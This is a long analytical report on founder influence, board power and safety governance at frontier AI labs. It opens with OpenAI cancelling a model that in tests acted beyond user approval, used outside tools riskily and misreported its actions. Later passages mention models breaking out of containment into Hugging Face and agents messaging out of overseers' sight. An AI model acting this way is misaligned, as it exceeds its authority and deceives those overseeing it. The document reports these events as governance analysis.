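OpenAI had planned to release GPT-6.1 Astra in ChatGPT and in Codex, its coding tool, in October 2026. On 28 September, the day before OpenAI's developer conference, the Wall Street Journal reported that the company had cancelled the launch. Saachi Jain, the head of safety systems, explained why in *OpenAI scraps launch of latest model over security concerns* (Ha, 2026). She said the model had become less "lazy", meaning less likely to give up on difficult tasks, but "didn't quite meet the bar" for staying within its authority and for telling users accurately what it had done.

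In tests, the model went ahead with work that users had not approved, sometimes using outside tools where that could be risky. It also misreported which actions it had taken, according to *开发者大会前夜，OpenAI取消原定发布的GPT-6.1 Astra*, 鲍's retelling of the Journal's article. Jain described a trade-off between these faults and laziness. Training that rewards a model for getting past obstacles can also teach it to get past deliberate restrictions.

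This was a safety decision, but safety overlaps with quality here, because a coding agent that falsely claims to have run tests is a worse product as well as a less safe one. According to OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), GPT-6 Astra drew about half as many flags for serious misbehaviour as the previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol, in a simulation of more than 54,000 coding tasks. The new version did worse than GPT-6 Astra on such tests, so releasing it would have reversed an improvement that OpenAI had advertised less than four weeks earlier.

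OpenAI's losses from cancelling GPT-6.1 Astra were limited. Customers already had GPT-6 Astra, and OpenAI had released two more GPT-6 models, Sol and Luna, the week before (Gangwar, 2026, *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied*). The company also planned to give the same base model more reinforcement learning and use it for later releases, so most of the money it had spent on pre-training was not wasted. OpenAI treated the cancellation as separate from the training pause then under way.

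Nobody has publicly tied the decision to a founder. Jain gave the explanation, and the company's review process could have produced the result without Altman. He may have approved the cancellation, as leadership can under the framework, but the most likely alternative was a delay until the next round of training, which is close to what happened.

### Anthropic and Claude Mythos

Anthropic, by contrast, first limited access to Claude Mythos, which was unusually good at finding security flaws. In April 2026 it gave a preview to about fifty organisations that run or maintain important software, so that they could repair flaws before similar models became common. It offered the public a safer version in June. Dianne Penn, a head of product management at Anthropic, told Axios that the company was being "deliberately more conservative" with that launch.

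Founders had much of the formal authority over this release. Under the 2024 version of Anthropic's safety framework, such decisions went to two co-founders: Dario Amodei, the chief executive, and Jared Kaplan, the officer in charge of the framework. But the announcement came from the company, and there is no public account of Amodei overruling anyone who wanted a wider release. A restricted release also had some commercial advantages, because a large model is expensive to run and fifty organisations need far fewer chips than millions of users. Even if Anthropic had ignored the danger, it would probably have started with a limited number of customers, though perhaps not the same ones.

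Amodei is more clearly linked to an earlier delay. TIME reported in 2024 that Anthropic had a working chatbot in the summer of 2022, and that Amodei chose to keep it inside the company for more safety tests because he feared starting a race. OpenAI released ChatGPT that November. If Amodei had chosen to release the chatbot, Anthropic might have been the company that brought chatbots to the public. This is one of the few cases in which a founder's belief seems to have made his company miss an obvious commercial opportunity, though nobody knew at the time how large it was.

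By 2026 Anthropic had become less willing to pause on its own. In February it withdrew a commitment to pause training if a model's abilities outpaced the company's safeguards. It argued in its new framework that the world could become less safe if one developer paused while others carried on without strong protections. In August, days before OpenAI disclosed its first pause, Anthropic said its safeguards made a pause unnecessary. Anthropic, run by founders who had left OpenAI in part over safety, kept training while Altman's lab paused. Anthropic could reply that its own models had not escaped isolation, because its staff had mistakenly given them internet access.

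### DeepSeek's R2 and Safe Superintelligence

Liang Wenfeng runs and controls DeepSeek, which he started with money from his hedge fund, High-Flyer. In a 2024 interview with the Chinese publication 暗涌 (Waves), he said DeepSeek's goal was AGI and that it was not in a hurry to build consumer products. He named mathematics and code, multimodal models, and language itself as its main research bets. Researchers could use the company's chips to try an idea without asking for approval. This freedom is unusual when a founder takes part in the research, and it reduces the discouraging effect that Aghion and Tirole describe.

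DeepSeek became famous in January 2025 for its R1 model. The next month Reuters reported, citing three people, that the company was hurrying to release a successor, R2, before its planned date in May. R2 was still unreleased in June, when The Information reported that Liang was not satisfied with its performance and that engineers were still working on it. DeepSeek did not respond when Reuters asked about the report.

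This looks like a founder insisting on quality, which Liang certainly had the power to do, but technical problems may also explain it. The Financial Times reported in August that DeepSeek had tried to train R2 on Huawei's chips, run into persistent failures and gone back to Nvidia's. If that is right, Liang may have had no finished model to reject. Another chief executive might have released whatever the company had in May. DeepSeek instead kept improving its existing line, and in August released V3.1, which combined ordinary answers and step-by-step reasoning in one model. Nothing in these accounts suggests that safety played a part.

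When Ilya Sutskever started Safe Superintelligence in June 2024 with Daniel Gross and Daniel Levy, he planned to release nothing for years. He had been OpenAI's chief scientist and had voted in 2023 to dismiss Sam Altman. He told Bloomberg that the new company's first product would be a safe superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, and that the company would do nothing else until then. He wanted to spare his researchers the pressure of competing with other labs' products.

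The decision not to sell products is closely tied to the founder, since it was the reason for founding the company. Investors put in about $3 billion, largely because of Sutskever's reputation. A comparable start-up run by almost anyone else would have needed a product. xAI, which Musk announced in July 2023, had a chatbot by that November.

Sutskever softened the plan in an interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel in November 2025. He said that superintelligence might take longer than he had hoped, and that it would be valuable for people to see powerful AI at work before then. He pointed out that engineers have made aircraft safer largely by studying failures in use, and doubted that anyone could make AI safe by thought alone. He said that even a company that went straight for superintelligence would have to release it gradually.

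Sutskever still cared about safety but had become less certain that secrecy would produce it, so the same concern that once led him to hold everything back now gave him a reason to release something. Altman has long argued along similar lines that frequent releases give society time to adjust. Sutskever's change of mind brought no immediate revenue, which makes his reasons a little easier to believe.

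### What decides the direction

The table compares the strength of the evidence that ties each decision to a founder.

| Decision | Main reason | Evidence for a founder's part |
|---|---|---|
| Short safety tests for GPT-4o, 2024 | Rivalry with Google | An allegation in a lawsuit against OpenAI |
| Delay of OpenAI's open-weight model, 2025 | Safety | Altman's own announcement |
| Launch of Grok 4, 2025 | Musk's announced date | Musk hosted the launch |
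| Loose limits on Grok's images, 2025–26 | Musk's dislike of restrictions | One source on a meeting, and his public remarks |
| Early release of GPT-5.2, 2025 | Rivalry with Google | Altman's memo on priorities, but not on the date |
| Delay of DeepSeek's R2, 2025 | Quality | The Information's account of Liang's views |
| No products at Safe Superintelligence | Sutskever's beliefs | His own stated plan |
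| Restricted release of Claude Mythos, 2026 | Safety | Formal authority only |
| OpenAI's August pause, 2026 | Safety | Altman's public defence of it |
| OpenAI's September pause, 2026 | Safety | None |
| Cancellation of GPT-6.1 Astra, 2026 | Safety and quality | None |

Founders do not push consistently in one direction. Altman hurried one model and delayed another within five months of 2025, with the same post and much the same powers. A simple calculation shows how that can happen without any change in his character. Suppose one more week of work would lower the chance of a serious failure by d, that the failure would cost H, and that a week's delay would lose the company L. It pays to wait if

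d × H > L

With invented figures of 1% for d and $5 billion for H, the week is worth $50 million. The founder should wait if a delay costs $30 million, but release the model if a rival's launch has raised that cost to $80 million. A founder who puts H at $1 billion would release it in both cases.

Rivalry affects release timing mainly through L, what a company loses by waiting. OpenAI launched GPT-4o a day before a Google event and GPT-5.2 three weeks after Google released a strong model, when waiting seemed likely to hurt it. Companies can lower L by all slowing down, which is the idea behind the public letter on "pacing" that safety experts and labs supported in 2026. Agreeing to slow down carries a legal risk. A lawsuit mentioned by Ha accuses OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and SpaceX of breaking competition law by doing so.

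The founder's beliefs affect the decision through the estimate of H, the harm a failure would do, which nobody can check before the failure happens. Musk seems to have thought that a less restrained Grok would do little harm, while Sutskever built a company around the opposite judgement. H also depends on whose losses the founder counts. A founder who counts only his own company's losses will set H lower than one who also counts damage to strangers, and a founder with voting control is freer than a hired executive to choose which losses to count.

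Evidence can also change the answer. The break-in at Hugging Face gave everyone at OpenAI a reason to raise their estimates of both d and H, whatever they had believed in June. This is probably why OpenAI's 2026 decisions are so hard to attribute to Altman. Different leaders are likely to act similarly once an incident is public and a written rule applies.

Reporting bias may make founders look more divided than they are. Most reports of haste come from unnamed employees, who have reason to speak up when a company overrules them, while most reports of restraint come from the companies, which like to publicise their caution, especially before selling shares. These reports would miss a founder who quietly pressed for more tests or shortened a pause.

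Even so, the best-documented cases of a founder changing the outcome are those where he went against most of the industry. Musk allowed images that other companies blocked, and Sutskever refused to sell products while other companies sold them. Altman's decisions in 2024 and 2025 followed Google's timetable more closely than they followed any settled view about how fast to release models, and a hired chief executive would probably have made most of them too.

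## What founder involvement tells staff and rivals

A founder can change what people do without making any decisions. Employees notice where he spends his time, and investors and competitors may too, so they have to guess what he knows that they don't.

### Why work persuades more than words

*Toward an Economic Theory of Leadership* (Hermalin, 1998) asks why people follow a leader who cannot force them to and has a reason to mislead them. Brin is in roughly that position at Google, because Gemini's engineers don't report to him and, as a large shareholder, he gains from their extra work even if the project turns out to be a poor use of their time.

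In a simple version of the model, a leader and a follower put in efforts e₁ and e₂ and equally share an output of θ(e₁ + e₂), where θ is the value of a unit of effort. Effort e places a burden of e²/2 on the person who makes it. If both know θ, one more unit of effort adds θ/2 to that person's share and e to their burden, so each stops at e = θ/2.

Now suppose only the leader knows θ. She could announce it, but she receives half of what the follower produces, so she wants him to work hard whatever θ is. He knows this, so he ignores her announcement.

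She can do better by working first, where he can see her. Say she works kθ, for some number k that he understands. He infers that θ is e₁/k and works half of that, e₁/(2k). Each extra unit of her effort therefore adds 1 + 1/(2k) units in total, and she chooses her effort so that her half of the gain equals the extra cost:

(θ/2)(1 + 1/(2k)) = kθ, which gives 4k² − 2k − 1 = 0

The positive solution is k ≈ 0.81. The leader works 0.81θ, well above the 0.5θ she would choose if the follower already knew θ. The follower works out θ correctly and contributes 0.5θ.

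The follower can believe the leader because exaggerating would leave her worse off. If θ is 1 and she wants him to think it is 2, she has to put in 1.62 units of effort. He then works twice as hard, but her own net benefit falls from 0.33 to zero. Even when she signals truthfully, she works harder than she otherwise would, which helps the pair because people who keep only half of what they produce work too little. Their combined net benefit rises from 0.75θ² to 0.86θ², and all of the improvement goes to the follower.

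The argument depends on the leader giving something up to do the work. Brin said that staying retired would have been "a big mistake", Fortune reported. Someone who enjoys the work might do it whether or not the project is promising, so his presence is weaker evidence of its promise than the same hours from someone who would rather be elsewhere. Staff may learn more from what the company gives up. According to Tech Brew, CNBC found Google's researchers frustrated that the company was selling scarce computing power to other labs, including Anthropic. Those sales seem to conflict with a founder telling staff to commit fully to Gemini.

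A founder's return is also ambiguous, unlike effort in the model. He may come back because the project has become more valuable or because the company is losing. Extra work may be worth a great deal if the company can still catch up, but if it can't, a good researcher might do better to accept a competitor's offer, an option the follower in the model doesn't have. Brin's presence could therefore persuade some engineers to work harder and others to look for another job.

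Gemini's engineers can see from test results when they are behind, so they hardly need Brin to tell them. They know less about whether Google's leaders will give them the chips to catch up, and they can probably learn more about that from his presence.

### The 2025 memo and the 2026 meeting

In February 2025 Brin sent a memo to the DeepMind staff who work on Gemini. The New York Times reported it first, and The Verge printed the full text in *Google’s cofounder tells AI staff to stop ‘building nanny products’*. Brin recommended being in the office at least every weekday, although Google asked for three days, and called 60 hours a week "the sweet spot of productivity". That is 50% longer than a standard week (Fortune, 2025). He said some people who worked far more could burn out or lose creativity, and he called the few who did the bare minimum unproductive and demoralising to everyone else.

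He also complained that Google's products were "overrun with filters and punts of various kinds", where a punt is a refusal or an evasive answer. He didn't distinguish harmless requests from dangerous ones. The Verge took this as pressure to remove Gemini's safeguards, and people who worked on the safeguards could reasonably have wondered how much the founder valued that work.

Some employees found the memo ironic because Brin was recommending 12-hour days after he and Page had retired in 2019, just before the AI boom, and arguably left Google without direction. By 2025 he was working on Gemini himself, which made the request more credible, but staff could remember his absence.

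The memo's first specific point was "Code matters most". Brin expected AGI to arrive when AI began improving itself, so he wanted Google's models to become very good at writing the company's own code. The memo therefore adds to the evidence from Cai's unnamed source that Brin was interested in recursive self-improvement.

In the memo, Brin told the Gemini staff that coding came first, but a few months later, in summer 2025, Google was neglecting coding, by one engineer's account. Either he did not press the point, or pressing it was not enough. Managers may have followed part of his advice, since he was writing about Google's internal code and the products they missed were coding agents for customers. Coding got much more attention in 2026, when, according to Fischer, Brin was working near the coding teams. This sequence fits Hermalin's argument that example persuades better than instruction,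 but Anthropic's success with coding agents explains the added attention at least as well.

Brin had also warned against working only at large scale because he thought it led people to tune models to the tests. According to Oreskovic (2026) in *Google's journey back to the AI frontier*, two of the insider sources for Bloomberg's sceptical report on Gemini 4 Argon said the model showed signs of such tuning.

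The April 2026 meeting is less well documented. One person told Cai that Brin addressed hundreds of employees and urged DeepMind to move faster. Google declined to answer questions about his recent involvement. The audience presumably knew that Gemini was behind, but in a meeting, unlike in private remarks, everyone present also learns that the others have heard the same thing. A project leader is more likely to give up chips for coding if she expects the other leaders to be under the same pressure. Cai doesn't describe how the audience reacted.

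### Morale at DeepMind

The engineer who praised Brin's hard work to Nolan also complained about constant 60-hour weeks and burnout. An employee can admire a founder's example and still be worn out by following it. In Hermalin's model, a follower can't burn out, because an hour worked today doesn't reduce what he can do next month.

Other staff complained about not seeing a founder. A former employee described Hassabis to Nolan as "known but not seen" and compared him unfavourably with Anthropic's Dario Amodei. Alex Turner, a safety researcher who resigned over Google's contract with the Pentagon, made a similar comparison with Amodei and Altman in Axios' *Google's slump in AI race driven in part by low morale* (2026). Google disputes that Hassabis was absent. These are a few people's opinions, but they suggest that some researchers want to see a founder around.

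Axios spoke to half a dozen current and former DeepMind employees in July 2026 and concluded that poor morale was contributing to model delays. Some blamed the Pentagon deal, which sources said often came up in exit interviews. Others were worn down by feeling one step behind competitors. Google disputed the link between morale and its models. It also said it was losing AI staff more slowly than a year earlier, and that more than 90% of people offered an AI job accepted.

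The Axios article doesn't mention Brin. By July he had been pressing staff for several months without lifting the mood, though morale might have been even lower without him. He could do little quickly about the causes employees named. He could not take back the Pentagon contract on his own, and staff would feel behind until the models improved.

In August, staff feared losing a founder. One engineer told Nolan that "a lot of people are quite upset" about Hassabis giving up the top job and about DeepMind losing some of its separate identity. Some wondered whether Google would eventually phase him out. Employees trying to form a union in London worried that American managers would be harder to negotiate with.

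Three people told Cai that at the all-hands meeting the next day, the leaders said daily work would stay the same. That may have been true, but London staff seem to have treated Hassabis's post as a sign that the lab would remain partly independent, and to have doubted this once the post was gone. Brin's memo 18 months earlier had also given them reason to expect less independence. He had asked for fewer reporting lines across countries, cities and buildings, which would be unwelcome to staff working in a different country from him.

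### Who leaves and who joins

Researchers' job moves may be better evidence than interviews, because changing jobs is a bigger step than complaining to a journalist. Nolan (2026), in *Google DeepMind is losing its grip on elite AI talent*, reports an analysis by the British company Zeki Data, which used public information to track 20,900 research and engineering staff at ten companies. In the second quarter of 2023, DeepMind hired about twelve research and engineering staff for each one who left. By the third quarter of 2026, the ratio had fallen to about two to one.

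That is almost exactly the period of Brin's return, so his presence did not stop DeepMind from losing ground. The ratio makes the decline look worse than it may be, though. If a lab's staff grows by a fraction g each year while a fraction x leaves, it has to hire g + x, and the ratio of hires to departures is

(g + x)/x = 1 + g/x

A fast-growing lab therefore has a high ratio even if its people are no more loyal. The last column of the table uses an invented departure rate of 15% for every lab.

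| Lab | Yearly growth in research and engineering staff | Hires per departure, by Zeki's count | Hires per departure if 15% left each year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google DeepMind | 27% | About 2 (third quarter of 2026) | 2.8 |
| OpenAI | 97% | 5.7 (2025) | 7.5 |
| Anthropic | 152% | 22 (2025) | 11.1 |

Growth alone could explain much of the gap between DeepMind and OpenAI. Anthropic probably does retain its staff unusually well. But having a founder in charge doesn't reliably produce a high ratio. Zuckerberg has more control than any of the others, yet Meta's ratio was only 3 in 2025. Google's statement about attrition could also be right, since slower hiring could lower its ratio even while a smaller share of its staff left.

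Zeki also found that specialists in language models and multimodal systems made up 19.2% of the people who left DeepMind in the past year and 15.6% of those who joined. Nolan calls this a net loss, but with two arrivals for every departure, DeepMind would lose about 19 of these specialists in 100 departures and gain about 31 in 200 arrivals. It would have more of them than before, though they would be a smaller proportion of its staff.

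About a quarter of the people who left went to Anthropic, 21% to Meta and 14% to OpenAI. The five current and former employees who spoke to Nolan gave much the same reasons as staff had for the June departures. A former engineer said that people who joined before 2023 thought they were joining a research lab and "suddenly they were asked to build products for Google". DeepMind had also made it harder to publish research, with a six-month embargo on some papers.

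A founder who urges everyone to concentrate on Gemini will appeal to researchers who want to build the best model and put off those who came for open-ended science. The AlphaFold2 paper has 29 named authors, 13 of whom have left DeepMind. The Financial Times reported that the lab had reassigned most of the paper's authors, some to Gemini. So Brin's involvement may have changed who wanted to work at DeepMind more than how many did, although the merger and the race with OpenAI would have pushed the lab towards products even without him.

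### Alphabet's share price

Alphabet's shares fell 4% on 5 August 2026, the day Hassabis's move became public, and Cai attributes the fall to the reorganisation. Pichai and Hassabis published memos timestamped 16:00 UTC, which is noon in New York and two and a half hours after trading opened. A full-day figure therefore includes trades made before the announcement.

Economists who study such events first subtract the price movement they would have expected without the event. For example, if the market fell 1% that day and Alphabet usually moves 1.2 times as much as the market, the market's fall would account for 1.2 of the four points.

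What remained would still be a combined reaction to Hassabis's move, Kavukcuoglu's promotion and Jeff Dean's departure. Investors may not have disliked all of the changes. CNBC's Arjun Kharpal thought they put more emphasis on making money from AI, according to a digest in The Week, *Google* (2026). If that emphasis had raised the share price by 1% and the departures had lowered it by 5%, the shares would have ended the day in the same place, so the price alone isn't enough to separate the two effects.

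It is even weaker evidence about Brin, whom neither memo mentioned. The market's reaction to his return can't be tested either, because he came back gradually over months and there was no announcement date. Alphabet's shares rose about 65% in 2025, while he was working on Gemini, but Lichtenberg attributes that to Gemini 3 and a popular image model. The June departures of Noam Shazeer and John Jumper would also make a poor test, because markets were falling worldwide over American interest rates when Fortune's *Defections from Google DeepMind prompt questions about Alphabet’s efforts* (2026) appeared.

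Some observers also doubt that Alphabet's value depends much on leading in models. Two days after the announcement, Albergotti (2026) wrote in *Google doesn’t need the LLM crown* that Google might never lead in language models again and that this likely didn't matter. If many investors agree with him, even a founder's large effect on Gemini would barely change Alphabet's share price.

### What rivals learn

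Knowledge about competitors can make a race more dangerous. In *Racing to the Precipice* (2016), Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman model teams that each choose a level of safety, s, between 0 and 1. Precautions slow a team down, so the team with the highest capability minus s wins, and its AI then causes a disaster with probability 1 − s. A team gets 1 if it wins safely, 0 after a disaster, and 1 − e if a rival wins safely, where e measures how much it minds losing. Suppose two teams know that their capabilities differ by Δ. If the stronger team chooses s, the weaker one can accept defeat, which is worth s(1 − e), or cut its own safety to just under s − Δ and win, which is worth about s − Δ. To stay ahead, the stronger team has to keep its safety low enough that overtaking isn't worthwhile:

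s = Δ/e, or 1 if Δ is larger than e

When a rival is closer, the leading team can take fewer precautions without losing its lead. If e = 1 and each team's capability is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1, the chance of disaster averages two-thirds when both teams know both capabilities. The average falls to one-half when neither team knows even its own capability, because no one can find out that the race is close and respond by cutting precautions.

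Brin's return would have this effect only if it changed what rivals believe about Δ. They already have better information, since they can test every model Google releases, and Anthropic, Meta and OpenAI together hire 60% of the people who leave DeepMind. His alarm might reveal something about models Google hasn't released, but rivals could interpret it in two ways. A rival that took it as a sign of weakness would think it had more time for safety work, while one that expected him to find the chips and close the gap would think it had less. The model treats capability as fixed, so it can't represent a lab that is behind and speeding up.

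Brin's public statements might instead affect e, how much the others mind losing. At Google's developer conference in May 2025, he made an unscheduled appearance and said, "We fully intend that Gemini will be the very first AGI." VentureBeat described this as a quiet declaration of war. A competitor who distrusts Google might become more determined to build AGI first, though every leading lab already assumed that Google was trying to.

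Nobody has reported a rival changing a release date or a safety test because Brin came back. The reactions on record are to products and money. OpenAI declared its "code red" after Google released Gemini 3. One engineer told Nolan that Google gave some staff better pay while Meta was making aggressive offers to AI researchers. Zuckerberg had a large part in those offers, so his involvement did change Google's behaviour, but Google would have had to respond to the same offers from anyone. Meta's Alexandr Wang was mocking Google's new Flash models when he posted "Gemini who?" on X in July 2026, three months after Brin had told DeepMind to hurry.

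## What boards, safety rules and the law can do

Directors can dismiss a founder who runs a company, shareholders can vote against him, the company's rules can give someone else a say over releases, and governments can fine the company or make it disclose more. OpenAI's board is the only one that has removed the founder in charge of a frontier lab. It dismissed Sam Altman in November 2023, and he was back within five days.

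### The dismissal of Sam Altman

In 2023 the board of a nonprofit controlled OpenAI, including the subsidiary that sold ChatGPT. Altman was one of its six directors. He had no shares in the company and no special votes, so four directors could remove him. On Friday 17 November, Ilya Sutskever, Helen Toner, Tasha McCauley and Adam D'Angelo did so, announcing that he had not been "consistently candid" with them. They also removed Greg Brockman as chairman, and he resigned from the company the same day.

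The board first made chief technology officer Mira Murati interim chief executive, then replaced her on Sunday night with Emmett Shear, a co-founder of the streaming site Twitch. Microsoft, which had invested about $13 billion in OpenAI but had no seat on the board, offered to hire Altman and Brockman to run a new AI lab. More than 700 of OpenAI's roughly 770 employees then signed a letter threatening to follow them unless the board resigned. Murati signed it, and so did Sutskever, who said he regretted his part in the dismissal. Many employees also had money at stake, because OpenAI was arranging for them to sell shares at an $86 billion valuation.

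Late on 21 November, OpenAI announced that Altman would return. Of the four directors who had voted against him, only D'Angelo stayed on the board. Altman did not regain his board seat at first, and he accepted an investigation by the law firm WilmerHale. According to Stokel-Walker (2026), in *As Anthropic Goes Public, Who Has the Power to Stop an AI*, the firm attributed his removal to a breakdown in trust, not concerns about AI safety. It also found that his conduct had not required the board to remove him, and he rejoined the board in March 2024.

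OpenAI's directors had the formal authority to dismiss Sam Altman and used it, but the company's value lay in its staff, who could leave together for a company that wanted them. The board also explained its decision badly, which gave employees little reason to support it. A fuller explanation might have won over some of them, though perhaps not those about to sell shares.

Toner gave her reasons in May 2024, when she told a podcast that Altman had for years withheld information from the board and had sometimes lied to it, Fortune (2024) reported. Her best-known example was the launch of ChatGPT in 2022, which she said directors had learned about on Twitter. She also accused him of giving the board inaccurate information about OpenAI's safety processes, according to SCMP's *Former OpenAI director details ousting of CEO Sam Altman*. Altman said he disagreed with her recollection. OpenAI had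 expected ChatGPT to be a low-key preview of technology it already offered, so he may not have thought the launch important enough to mention, but whatever the reason, directors cannot delay a launch they have not heard about.

The dispute over GPT-4 Turbo concerned a safety rule requiring a joint board of OpenAI and Microsoft staff to review new models before release. The Wall Street Journal reported in 2025 that Altman had told Murati that the legal department considered this review unnecessary for GPT-4 Turbo. When she asked the company's top lawyer, he denied having said so. The newspaper also reported that Altman had told directors the joint board had approved three changes to GPT-4, but Toner could find approval for only one. OpenAI presented GPT-4 Turbo eleven days before its directors dismissed Altman.

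Sutskever testified in October 2025 that he had written a 52-page memo for the independent directors that accused Altman of "a consistent pattern of lying". Most of his evidence came from Murati, and he conceded that some of it was second-hand. The directors therefore depended heavily on two executives, and had almost no support inside the company once both backed Altman's return.

OpenAI's unusual structure only partly explains why its board gave way. Something similar happened in November 2026 at the chipmaker Nvidia, an ordinary public company, after co-founder Jensen Huang resigned as chief executive over reports about his private life that raised a national security question. The chair said the board did not plan to reinstate him, but within days the directors voted unanimously to do so, according to Nolan (2026) in *Nvidia board votes unanimously to reinstate Jensen Huang*. President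 Trump had called for Huang's return the day before the vote. Orton (2026), in *Jensen Huang reinstated at Nvidia after unanimous vote*, reports that Trump said the government had no evidence of unlawful conduct and saw no security risk.

CBS News' *Huang's return as Nvidia CEO raises questions about its board, experts said* quotes a governance expert who thought the directors had shown a "lack of courage". The directors could reply that the government had answered the main objection. Huang, like Altman, had too few votes to protect himself. Both returned because people with influence over each company thought it would be worse off without him. A board that dismisses a celebrated founder can expect similar pressure.

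### Musk v. OpenAI

Elon Musk asked a court to remove Altman and Brockman, with whom he had co-founded OpenAI, and to dismantle the for-profit company (Ruwitch, 2026). He also asked for OpenAI and Microsoft to hand up to $150 billion to the nonprofit. Musk had put $38 million into OpenAI in its early years, and he accused the two men of secretly turning a charity into a money-making business.

Musk sued OpenAI in 2024, four years after his last contribution. After a three-week trial in Oakland, California, the nine jurors took about two hours to find, on 18 May 2026, that he had sued too late. Their verdict was advisory, but the judge adopted it and dismissed his claims, according to OPB's *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk* (2026). Daily Sabah's *OpenAI wins courtroom battle as jury rejects Musk lawsuit* points out that the case ended before jurors could consider whether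 the founders had broken their promises.

Such a lawsuit could in theory do what OpenAI's board had failed to do, and an employee revolt could not have reversed the result. But few people have the legal standing to bring one or the money to pursue it, and Musk had a rival lab that would have benefited if he had won. The case's main contribution was testimony under oath, including Sutskever's account of 2023 and evidence from the head of the committee that now oversees safety at OpenAI.

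### The OpenAI Foundation

In October 2025 OpenAI turned its business into a public benefit corporation, a company that must weigh a stated public purpose alongside profit. The nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, owns 26% of it. A special class of stock gives the Foundation the sole right to appoint the company's directors, as well as the right to remove them. The California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025) with OpenAI sets out these terms. It also states that directors may consider only the company's mission, not shareholders' financial interests, on safety questions.

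The Foundation's Safety and Security Committee can require new safeguards or halt a release, even if OpenAI's own risk thresholds would allow the release. Its chair, the computer scientist Zico Kolter, sits on the Foundation's board but not on the company's. He can attend the company's board meetings and receives everything its directors regularly receive. The Foundation must notify the attorney general before materially changing the committee's authority.

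Kolter testified at the Musk trial that the committee had twice formally asked for a model to be delayed. He said its requests for more information had delayed other models, and that nobody had pushed back. Not For Private Gain (2026), a campaign group critical of the restructuring, quotes this testimony but notes that OpenAI has not disclosed the dates or reasons. Kolter was describing his own committee's work, but under oath, and his testimony is the best evidence that people outside management have changed release dates at a frontier lab. The lack of pushback may mean that Altman respects the committee, or that it has asked only for delays he could easily accept.

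Not For Private Gain also found no public evidence that the committee, whose members all work part-time, has any staff of its own. Nobody outside OpenAI knows whether the committee had heard about earlier containment failures when OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face in July 2026. In May, one OpenAI team had noticed AI agents communicating through an improvised message board but hadn't understood what it meant. The committee can't halt something it hasn't been told about, so it depends on OpenAI's staff to inform it, much as the 2023 board did.

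It also depends on directors with two loyalties, since nearly everyone on the Foundation's board, including Altman, also sits on the company's board. Delaware News' *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025) lists a requirement that, within a year, at least two Foundation directors not sit on the company's board. Kolter was the only such director until September 2026, when the alignment researcher Paul Christiano joined the Foundation's board and its safety committee. He attends the company's board meetings as a non-voting observer. In *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board*, Christiano (2026) says he does not think the industry, including OpenAI, is on course to reduce the risk of losing control of AI to an acceptable level, so he is unlikely to assume that a release is safe.

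The Foundation could still get Altman dismissed by replacing the company's directors, but staff and investors could respond as they did in 2023, when hundreds of staff threatened to leave. The committee's power to delay a model may be more useful because a delay would affect staff and investors much less, and few researchers would resign over a month's wait.

OpenAI could try to renegotiate these terms before selling shares to the public. One critic told Fortune (2026) that he would not be surprised if OpenAI asked the attorneys general to change the deal because investors disliked the structure. OpenAI would need California's written consent to end the agreement.

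### Anthropic's trust

Anthropic divides control between its founders and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a group of outsiders with no financial stake in the company. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed before it sold shares to the public that November, says that the trust can elect and remove four of the board's seven directors. A company owned by the seven co-founders holds one share with 50.1% of the votes on most other matters, including the election of the other three directors.

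The founders lose this advantage if they fall out or leave. *Anthropic's dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reports that when most of them cannot agree on how to vote the share, its votes split in the same proportions as the public's. The share disappears if fewer than three founders remain at the company for 90 days. The trust's special share has no expiry date.

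The trustees could therefore choose four directors willing to dismiss Dario Amodei, even though he and his co-founders can win any ordinary shareholder vote. As far as is known, the trust has used its power only to appoint directors, among them Vas Narasimhan, who runs the drugmaker Novartis. In October 2026 one of the trust's four board seats was empty, which left three directors chosen by the trust and three by shareholders. *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, explains that Amodei, as chief executive, could then break a tie. The trust therefore had no working majority until it filled the seat.

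Others can also override the trust. Fortune reported in June that a large enough majority of investors can end it. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, Mowshowitz (2026) reads the filing as allowing the founders to overrule the trust if the employees vote with them. The trust agreement is not public, so it is hard to judge how easily either could happen. The founders also helped choose the first trustees, although the trust has since added people with reputations of their own to protect, such as Ben Bernanke, the former Federal Reserve chairman.

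Even a fully independent trust would have little role in an ordinary release. Bilanz's *Wer bei Anthropic vor dem Börsengang wirklich mitbestimmt* (2026), which carries a Wall Street Journal report, describes the trust as able to stop company decisions, but its main power in the filing is over who sits on the board. The law scholar Kevin Frazier told Stokel-Walker that he had seen no explicit requirement for managers to defer to the board on whether to release a dangerous model. According to KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?*, the board does have a safety and risk committee, made up of Narasimhan and the former White House official Chris Liddell. The trust appointed both men, so it could have a view of releases through the committee if managers consult the committee early enough.

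### Shareholder votes

Outside shareholders at Alphabet and Meta regularly ask for an end to unequal voting rights, but the founders outvote them. At Meta's 2026 meeting, such a proposal failed even though more than three-quarters of the outside votes were probably in favour.

A similar proposal at Alphabet has won about 30% of the vote in recent years. Page and Brin have nearly 53% of all the votes, so more than 60% of the outside votes must have supported it. Unlike Zuckerberg, neither founder could defeat the proposal alone. If Brin added his 25% to the outsiders' 30%, it would pass over Page's objection, and Page's votes could likewise pass it over Brin's.

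Even if a majority backed a shareholder proposal to end the founders' extra votes, the founders would keep them for the time being. Such proposals are advisory, and at a Delaware company such as Alphabet, the board must propose a charter change before shareholders can adopt it. A majority vote would embarrass the directors, but they owe their seats to the founders.

### Who approves a release

A safety framework can require someone other than the founder to approve a release, but management usually writes the framework and appoints the people who apply it. The table gives the approval rules in each company's main framework, with the date of the version that set them.

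| Company | Who approves | Can a founder overrule them? |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI (April 2025) | The chief executive or someone he designates | Altman has the final say within management, but the Foundation's committee can halt a release |
| Anthropic (October 2024) | The chief executive and the officer in charge of the framework | Both were co-founders |
| Google DeepMind (September 2025) | An internal governance body | Brin has no stated role; Pichai could presumably overrule it |
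| Meta (February 2025) | Senior decision-makers, whom the framework does not name | Yes, Zuckerberg is their superior |
| xAI (August 2025) | Nobody named; staff "risk owners" handle particular dangers | Yes, Musk is their superior |

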